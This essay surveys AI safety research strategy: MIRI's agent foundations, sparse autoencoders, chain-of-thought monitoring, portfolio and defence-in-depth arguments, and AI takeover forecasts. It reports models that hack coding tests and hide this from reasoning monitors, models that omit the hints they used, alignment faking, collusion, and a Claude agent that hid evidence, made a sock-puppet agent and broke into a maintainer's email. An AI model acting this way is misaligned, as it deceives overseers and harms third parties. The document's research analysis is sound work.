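The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, made one of the field's earliest bets. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which Yudkowsky assumed would also be more moral than people. He soon decided this was completely wrong. From 2013, according to MIRI's own history, the institute concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making.

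Because nobody knew how advanced AI would work, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to develop basic concepts that engineers could use later. MIRI (2015) looked for problems that researchers could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", such as making an AI safe if it had a very simple goal and its designers had plenty of computing power.

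One of these problems was logical uncertainty. If nobody has calculated the trillion-trillionth digit of pi, a sensible person would say it has a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory can't give this answer, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Other problems were how an agent should make decisions when others can predict what it will decide, and how it could trust a more capable successor without working out everything the successor would do.

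In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a solution to the first problem. They imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if the statement is true, so the share's price acts as a probability. They considered prices good if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that a program can set such prices, but the program is far too slow for practical use.

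#### A dated judgement from outside

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, reviewed five of MIRI's results in 2016, including an early account of logical induction, with help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might achieve in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which uses large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years.

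Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, quantified these doubts the following year in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He thought MIRI's best argument was that basic science often proves useful in ways nobody can predict, as it did for Maxwell and Turing. But he found no case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He gave the work about a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if it matured and researchers did little else. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he thought training AI systems to reason as people do was more promising.

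These forecasts look accurate so far. The leading AI systems all use deep learning and learn from human writing and feedback, and their developers do not appear to use logical induction to make them safe.

The advisers had interests of their own, though. Three of the four, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were machine-learning researchers, and the fourth, Paul Christiano, was developing the approach Dewey preferred. Christiano was nevertheless the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested this might be because he had thought about the subject longest.

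MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was true, a poor review was about equally likely either way, and by Bayes's rule it should hardly have changed anyone's opinion. But any approach could use this defence to escape outside judgement, and Open Philanthropy saw no better way to find out whether MIRI had made progress.

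#### What MIRI concluded

In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had praised the logical induction paper (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). By then MIRI was already moving much of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme that aimed to build AI on foundations that would be easier to make safe than ordinary neural networks.

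MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that this later programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the institute's director, did not know whether the cause was how MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. The announcement did not cover the mathematical programme, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale.

MIRI (2024) later judged the whole field more harshly, saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now prioritizes persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. But an employee giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. The employee also thought that MIRI's private estimates of its projects' chances had been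 fairly accurate, but outsiders can't check this without a dated list of those estimates.

An approach can be right and still progress too slowly to meet a deadline. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic ideas. If so, their failures amount to far fewer than 10 to 20 independent tests. Now that AI systems can prove major theorems, a small group of theorists might also get much further than MIRI did if proofs were the bottleneck. It is less clear how much AI will help if the difficulty was finding the right definitions.

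### Sparse autoencoders

At each stage of its work, a language model represents what it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers want to read the model's concepts from this list, but a single number rarely stands for a single concept. Networks can store more concepts than they have numbers. For example, a network with two numbers can store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. These concepts will seldom interfere with each other if they rarely occur together.

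A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to unpack these concepts. It approximates the model's activity $x$ as a sum of features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active (never less than zero), and $b$ is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

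The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises heavy use of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers then look at the passages of text that activate each feature and try to name it.

#### Rising hopes

Anthropic tried this on a very small language model in 2023 and found thousands of features that people could interpret. Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, wrote that October that tangled concepts, once his greatest worry about the approach, were now mainly an engineering problem. In May 2024 his team reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models. Some related to deception and flattery, and one to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model began to say it was the bridge.

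OpenAI's results from June 2024 already gave reason for caution. Its researchers used an autoencoder to extract 16 million features from GPT-4. When they replaced the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, which meant the features had missed a lot of the information GPT-4 uses.

#### DeepMind's test

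Google DeepMind had invested heavily too, and in July 2024 it released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for other researchers. The following March, Lewis Smith and colleagues at the company published "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". They had tested whether the features found by sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests from users, including requests unlike those used to build the detector.

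They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that researchers had used for years. A probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results and gives a warning if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector using about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

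The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much into them. This judgement deserves extra weight because the team was giving up on some of its own work, as von Braun did when he dropped Earth orbit rendezvous.

Other groups found related problems at about the same time. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets, in difficult conditions such as having few examples, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that only about 30 per cent of the features matched. If the features were simply the model's own concepts, far more of them should have matched.

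#### The case for continuing

The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that DeepMind tested them on a task that suits probes. Researchers can build a probe for harmful requests because they know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

In June 2025, OpenAI published a study of why a model trained to give bad advice in one narrow area starts to misbehave in others. An autoencoder helped the researchers find a "toxic persona" feature that predicted whether a model would misbehave in this way. Anthropic had earlier trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but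 their contribution is hard to separate from that of the training data.

Researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders after DeepMind's announcement. Arb Research lists 44 pieces of work on these and similar methods for the year to November 2025, the most for any interpretability agenda, and describes their funders as "everyone, roughly". In December 2025 DeepMind released a new set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models. That month its interpretability team also published a plan to start from practical safety problems and use the simplest tool that works, instead of trying to understand a whole network.

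In 2026 sparse autoencoders seem to be one tool among several, and fewer people expect them to be the foundation of the field. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the July workshop, still lists interpretations that "assume the wrong structure" among the field's shortcomings.

Researchers could have discovered the weakness sooner. Linear probes were well known and needed little compute, so a comparison like DeepMind's was possible in 2024, when the first autoencoders for large models appeared. But much of the early work measured how accurately the features reproduced a model's activity and how few were active at once. Improvements on these measures did not reliably make the tools more useful.

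### Reading a model's reasoning

From 2024, developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, because this improved the answers. Almost by accident, this also gave safety researchers another source of evidence, since people or other AI models can read the reasoning and look for signs of cheating or deception.

Few early agendas planned for AI that thinks in English, and in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had no reason to expect it. Dewey came closer in 2017. In his preferred approach, people would train an AI to reason in steps they approved of, so a seriously harmful decision would have to come from a series of approved steps. By 2022 researchers knew that language models solved more problems when they wrote out their steps, so an attentive observer had about two years' warning.

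In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that reading a model's written reasoning can help catch it cheating. The model was learning to program and had found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. It often wrote that it was going to cheat. A second model caught about 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read this reasoning, and about 60 per cent when it saw only the first model's actions.

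Baker's team then tried penalising the model for thoughts about cheating. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. The researchers advised developers not to penalise models during training for the content of their written reasoning. That July, more than 40 researchers from competing companies and other organisations called written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and warned that ordinary changes in training could destroy it.

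#### Google's accident

In October 2026, "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" reported that Google had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Baker's team had done deliberately. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

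The model openly discussed fewer shortcuts, but that did not mean it was taking fewer. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had found the same effect in an experiment 19 months earlier. They had warned other developers that the approach could fail in this way, without saying whether developers would keep it working.

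Baker's experiment also shows a weakness in Dewey's proposal. If the written steps don't produce the decision, people can approve every step and still get a harmful result.

#### Does the model need to write it down?

Even without such a penalty, a model may leave something important out of its reasoning. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 39 per cent.

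Scott Emmons and colleagues at DeepMind replied that using a hint is easy, so a model doesn't need to write about it. When they gave models harder tasks that required written reasoning, the models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing. This is encouraging, because a complicated plan to cause serious harm would probably need a lot of reasoning. But as models improve, they will be able to do more without writing anything down. Developers may also find it more efficient to let models reason in numbers that people cannot read.

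Arb Research estimated that between 10 and 100 people were working on this approach in 2025, funded mainly by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its future depends less on these researchers than on the much larger teams that decide how the companies train their models. If one of those teams finds that a model performs better with unreadable reasoning, the approach could disappear for commercial reasons, even if it worked well.

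### Why there is no final winner or loser

Most of the evidence on these bets comes from AI systems that people could still check, although the bets concern systems for which that is no longer possible. Baker's team knew when its model was cheating because the programming tasks were simple enough to inspect. DeepMind's researchers could score their detectors because people had already labelled the requests as harmful or harmless.

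A tool that does well under these conditions may fail later. Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at finding harmful requests, but nobody had trained the model in that test to evade the probes. The summary of the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* mentions probes that models learn to evade, as well as tests graded by experts whom the models have already surpassed. A tool that loses today could also succeed later in an improved form, as neural networks did.

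Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment could be adapted into a fairer contest. One group could secretly give several models different faults, and teams using rival approaches could try to find them with equal time and computing power. The organisers would know which faults they had planted, even if the models were too capable for the teams to judge from the models' work alone. The results would be convincing only to the extent that planted faults resemble those that arise in ordinary training, and nobody yet knows how closely they do.

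## Should AI safety research spread its effort over many approaches?

If nobody can tell which safety approaches will still work on more capable AI, an obvious response is to fund a wide range of them. Several AI safety researchers have recommended this, for different reasons. Others think it could waste the field's limited people and time.

### The case for a wide portfolio

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that every safety research plan rested on guesses, because researchers did not know what design, algorithms or objectives future AI would have. She wanted different teams to work from different guesses, so that at least some of the guesses would be right.

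Researchers in industry tended to assume that advanced AI would resemble the systems they already had, so they ran experiments on those. MIRI assumed less resemblance and worked from first principles. Some people wanted to define safety concepts directly. One paper, for example, divided the world into about 20 billion variables to measure how much an AI was changing it. Others wanted an AI to learn from human feedback, which had taught one system to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to specify. Researchers also disagreed about whether a unified system would be easier to make safe than one built from many separately trained parts. Krakovna thought too few people were studying systems built from parts.

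By this standard, a project's value depends on what everyone else is doing. Krakovna called MIRI's research "somewhat controversial" but valued it because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. Counting assumptions seems right, since approaches that share one can fail together. But a funder can only cover assumptions somebody has thought of. Krakovna's list did not include whether an AI would write out its reasoning in English, and this written reasoning later became a valuable source of evidence for safety researchers.

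Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a related case in their 2022 essay series Pragmatic AI Safety, arguing that a sensible choice for one researcher can be a bad policy for a field. A researcher usually has to specialise, so it may be best to choose the approach with the highest expected value. If everyone does this with similar estimates, the field ends up working on a single approach. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this had already happened when early safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), partly because it seemed more general, while most machine-learning researchers worked on other kinds of deep learning. The example is less clear-cut now that developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

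Their other argument, which does not rely on hedging, is that AI safety depends on several things at once, including whether a safety method exists, what it costs, whether the companies building AI care about safety, and whether a less careful developer gets there first. Suppose a method has a 90 per cent chance of working, and developers have an independent 10 per cent chance of using it. The chance of both is 9 per cent. Perfecting the method would raise this only to 10 per cent, while increasing the chance of use to 30 per cent would raise it to 27 per cent. A field that works only on methods can therefore neglect the factor where improvement would help most.

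Hendrycks and Woodside also compared research to investment. An interpretability researcher objected that investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk, whereas AI safety researchers should want the largest expected reduction in the chance of disaster. The objection is correct about investors, but there is still a case for variety. If one success is enough, spreading people across approaches can raise the chance of success, as it did for Kitcher's chemists.

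Adam Shimi distinguished four kinds of pluralism and suggested when each is useful.

| What varies | Example | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The methods of one researcher or group | Archaeologists reconstructed a Maya sacrifice from burnt remains, isotopes, colonial texts, oral stories, buildings and images | Evidence is scattered, so no single method finds much |
| The approaches to one version of a problem | Rival explanations of how electricity splits water | There are several good places to look for evidence |
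| The ways of making the problem precise | Chemists' different working definitions of an atom | More than one version of the problem leads to progress |
| The problem itself | Shimi could not find a good one | Evidence about one problem also bears on the other |

Shimi expected the second and third kinds to help most often. He was wary of the fourth, because researchers with a choice of problems tend to drift towards the easier ones. That is acceptable in a field where the aim is knowledge in general, but AI safety researchers have a particular problem to solve.

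These conditions are reasonable but hard to check in advance, because nobody can know how many good places there are to look for evidence until somebody starts looking. Shimi left applying them to AI safety for later work and chose not to address whether the field has enough people.

### Spreading bets and stacking safeguards

A field can benefit from several approaches in two ways. It can try many in the hope that one solves the problem, or developers can use several on the same AI system, so that harm occurs only if they all fail. The second strategy is called defence in depth. Nuclear engineers use it when they build a reliable reactor, monitor it and plan for emergencies.

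Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a simple example of why it matters whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a developer uses ten safeguards that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with a single safeguard.

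An approach that is a poor solution on its own can still be a good safeguard alongside others. It would be reckless to rely solely on a monitor that catches 70 per cent of dangerous behaviour, but it could be well worth adding to other safeguards. Developers who combine safeguards also don't need to know which one is preventing harm, whereas a field looking for a single solution has to recognise which approach works.

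However, safeguards have to work together. Dung and Mai think developers could easily combine training from feedback with tools that read or alter a model's internals. Some other proposals would require training the whole system differently. One safeguard can also weaken another. For example, penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less useful to monitors. And a capable AI, unlike a faulty reactor, might search for a way past every safeguard at once.

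Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having already developed another way to train them. A reserve method could be worth funding even if no company wanted to use it today.

### Would the safeguards fail together?

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, of the universities of Bochum and Bonn, chose seven techniques for making AI behave as intended:

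- Human feedback: developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback: another AI rates the answers, using principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will not copy the supervisor's mistakes.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the pattern inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
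- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task among several weaker AI systems, and a new AI learns to do what the person and the group did together. The process then repeats.

They also chose seven conditions that might make a technique fail. They worked through all 49 combinations by argument, drawing on published research, and did no experiments. "Yes" in the table means the technique might fail under that condition.

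| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| The AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
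| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Training in one kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training could fail under the same conditions, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three techniques are the cheapest and the closest to what companies already do. If a developer used all three, they could all fail under five of the seven conditions.

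Representation engineering and Scientist AI overlap least, as the only pair for which no row has a "yes" or question mark under both. But Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build it. Dung and Mai think a publicly funded project might be better placed to try. They also suggest a more affordable option, which is to combine representation engineering with debate, since bad generalisation is the only condition that threatens both.

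Six of the seven techniques could fail under that condition. Research on how safety training carries over to new situations could therefore strengthen almost all of them, and might be a better use of money than developing an eighth technique with the same weakness.

#### How much can the table show?

A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. That chance could be 2 per cent or 80 per cent, so nobody can calculate the overall risk from the table.

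Dung and Mai also consider the conditions one at a time. In their analysis, collusion can defeat debate, and early faking can defeat representation engineering. If each condition has a 20 per cent chance of arising and the two are independent, both arise 4 per cent of the time. But an AI that hides its goals from its developers may also be more willing to collude. If the two conditions always arose together, both safeguards could fail 20 per cent of the time, even though no single condition defeats both.

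The paper's text sometimes differs from its table. The text says that amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, which would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four. It also says that Scientist AI could fail at very high capability, because a superintelligent system might manipulate people even if it had no goals at first. In one place it treats representation engineering as safe from bad generalisation, which contradicts the table. The ranking of the most promising techniques is therefore uncertain. The overlap among the three feedback techniques is clearer, because all three depend on somebody judging a model's outputs correctly.

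The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently. Researchers could measure some of the overlap directly by planting faults in models and recording which ones each safeguard misses. If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of the faults and fail independently, only 1 per cent should get past both. If 8 per cent get past both, the second safeguard adds very little.

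### Could most approaches miss the point?

MIRI's Nate Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans in 2022 and concluded that most of them did not address the central difficulty. He expects an AI's abilities to begin extending rapidly to many new areas at some point, while the goals its developers trained into it will not. His main analogy is evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented birth control once they were intelligent enough.

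A plan to train AI to be truthful, for example, does not explain why truthfulness would survive this change better than any other trained goal. Another plan would divide AI into many narrow services to avoid the difficulty, but Soares doubts that this would work. He supports interpretability research but thinks its current goals are too modest.

Soares objects to counting approaches, but he does not want the field to concentrate on one. He wrote that he would become more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas aimed at the central difficulty, even if he expected each one to fail. This is reasonable because if a hundred independent attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed.

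But those hundred agendas would all assume that the sudden change is coming. Soares imagines a critic who calls him overconfident and points out that nobody tried to correct people's goals as they evolved to be more intelligent, whereas AI developers can try to correct an AI's. If the critic is right, some of the plans Soares dismisses may be enough. AI has become far more capable since 2022 without an obvious break of this kind, but Soares did not expect much advance evidence, so this hardly tests his view.

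Without settling the dispute, a funder could ask every applicant what their method would do if an AI's abilities suddenly outran its training, and give a reasonable share of the money to those who have an answer.

#### When researchers converge

John Wentworth, whose research is among the few plans that Soares thinks address the difficulty, said in an interview that people tend towards similar views the longer they work on AI safety. He, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had started from very different places and ended up studying basically the same question: what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. This kind of agreement may be a good sign. One reader concluded that researchers should not abandon a question like this merely to make the field more varied.

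The agreement between Wentworth, Garrabrant and Christiano is evidence that the question matters, but the evidence is weaker if they didn't reach that agreement independently. Chemists had good reason to trust H2O when gas volumes and replacement experiments both supported it. But the three researchers belonged to a small community in which many people had read the same few authors and could have picked up the same mistakes. One researcher who had come from numerical computing and disliked MIRI's approach thought the field was more varied than its critics claimed. People who agree on a question can still try several approaches to it, which is the second of Shimi's four kinds of pluralism.

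### Too few people and too little time

The interpretability researcher who objected to the comparison with investment also pointed out that working on an approach alone is very hard, so each of the first few people to join may help more than the one before. If a safety method is useful only once it is finished, a small field that splits into many teams might not finish any methods.

This is a good reason not to start dozens of one-person projects, but the field is very uneven. If ten people left training from feedback for a small theoretical agenda, training from feedback would lose less than 2 per cent of its staff, by Arb Research's estimates, and the small agenda could more than double in size. But the ten might not be good at the new work, since researchers are often much more productive in one area than another. A funder could probably spread the field's effort more easily by backing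 newcomers who already want to work on a neglected approach.

#### Safety work that speeds up AI

Human feedback made language models better behaved and also much more useful. Soares worries that some people who enter the field end up doing "capabilities work with a thin veneer of alignment research".

A safety project that speeds up AI leaves every other safety project with less time, and a field with more projects is more likely to include one like this. The centrifuge's failure to produce uranium for the bomb project was a more ordinary failure, because it did not make the other methods any harder to develop.

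Hendrycks and Woodside recommended favouring research that improves safety relative to capability, and they thought more than a dozen lines of research could do so. This rule is sensible but can be hard to apply in advance. Soares, for example, supports interpretability research but thinks it might help developers build more powerful AI long before it is good enough to make that AI safe.

#### Christiano's three years

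In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and even a president has no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

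These are one researcher's estimates, but they would considerably change which approaches to choose. A method that needs ten years of work is no use if takeover comes in three. But the deadline is uncertain, so a funder shouldn't necessarily drop the method. Suppose a quick approach has a 10 per cent chance of working no matter when superintelligence arrives, while a slow one has a 40 per cent chance if researchers get ten years and none otherwise. The slow approach is the better bet if the chance of getting ten years is more than 25 per cent.

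A short deadline also makes it riskier to try approaches one at a time. Christiano does not claim to know which one to choose. According to Patel's summary, he thinks better ways of grading models will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find the solution.

Christiano also wants AI companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. A pause would make every unfinished safety approach more valuable, though it would not solve the technical problem. In 2022, Soares supported attempts at cooperation between AI companies but expected those attempts to fail.

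### Do the lessons of earlier contests apply?

Nelson's advice to build several prototypes assumed that the Air Force could fly them and see which was good. AI safety researchers have no equally reliable way to test their approaches, which reduces the benefit of having many.

Suppose there are $n$ independent approaches, each with a probability $p$ of being sound. A test passes every sound approach but also passes a share $f$ of the unsound ones. Developers then pick one at random from those that passed. The chance that they pick a sound one is

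$$p \times \frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}, \qquad q = p + (1-p)f$$

where $q$ is the chance that any given approach passes the test. If $p$ is 20 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Share of unsound approaches that pass | One approach | Five approaches | Ten approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 per cent | 20% | 58% | 69% |
| 50 per cent | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

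With a perfect test, going from five approaches to ten raises the chance that developers choose a sound one by 22 percentage points. When half of the unsound approaches pass the test, the extra five add almost nothing, because they give developers more unsound approaches to choose from as well as more sound ones. Cutting the share of unsound approaches that pass to 25 per cent would help much more, raising the chance with five approaches from 33 to 46 per cent. A field with poor tests may therefore gain more from improving them than from adding approaches.

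Defence in depth is another solution. If developers can use every approach that passes the test, and one sound approach is enough to prevent harm, they don't have to pick the right one. With five approaches, the chance of being protected returns to 67 per cent, however bad the test is at rejecting unsound ones. This is a strong reason to prefer approaches that developers can combine.

#### No second attempt

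When the plutonium gun design failed in 1944, Oppenheimer could move his staff to implosion. After an AI takeover of the kind Christiano describes, nobody could switch to another approach. Researchers can still learn by trial and error on weaker systems, but how much that helps depends on whether the dangerous failures appear there first.

Christiano has argued that researchers will be able to study many AI safety problems in the laboratory. He thinks they can almost certainly use laboratory experiments to study how models game their grading and measure whether a remedy works. If deceptive behaviour turns out to be a real problem, he gives a better than even chance that they can study it in the same way. If he is right, funders can use staged tests and cut the approaches that perform poorly. Soares expects the most important change to come with little warning. In that case, success on today's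 models is weak evidence of success on later ones, and funders should keep some approaches that do badly in current tests.

AI safety also differs in the reliability it requires. The Manhattan Project needed a bomb design that worked, and NASA needed a flight plan that could land a crew, but a safeguard on a widely used AI has to work again and again. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous act, independently of the others, it has a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one through in a thousand attempts. At 99.99 per cent, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. An unexciting approach that removes most of the remaining failures could therefore be worth more to AI safety than it would have been to the Manhattan Project.

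### When AI agents do the research

AI agents are making it easier to try ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

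The case for trying several approaches at once is stronger when early tests take fewer resources. The objection that skilled people are too scarce is also weaker, because three researchers with good AI agents may be able to run experiments that once needed a much larger team. A neglected approach could then get a fair trial without taking many people from the popular ones.

But agents will not help every approach equally. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended research questions. An agent can more easily test and score a hundred versions of a sparse autoencoder than work out what a theory of safe AI should try to prove. By making experiments easier to run,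 agents could therefore draw even more effort towards approaches that already have a convenient measure, even when that measure is misleading.

Agents may also overlook the same flaw in every approach if one model proposes the ideas, runs the experiments and reviews the results. The simulations of research teams that all consult one AI suggest that sharing a model could reduce variety even while early results improve. Using models from several companies should help, though they have learned from much of the same text. People could also choose the assumptions themselves and ask the agents to develop an approach that would still work if the most popular assumption were false.

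Dishonest agents would be harder to guard against. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from Christiano's lectures in which a Claude agent, given a challenge by the UK AI Security Institute, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

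An agent willing to do this to complete a task might also report a safety experiment as successful when it was not. If agents did most of the research on every approach, all the approaches would depend on the agents' reports being honest. Mathematicians did not have to trust Claude to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with it, because Lean checked every step. Most claims about AI safety have no such checker. Christiano's hope that AI systems will solve the problem therefore depends on people first finding reliable ways to check those systems' research. A funder who shares that hope should be funding several approaches to checking it now.
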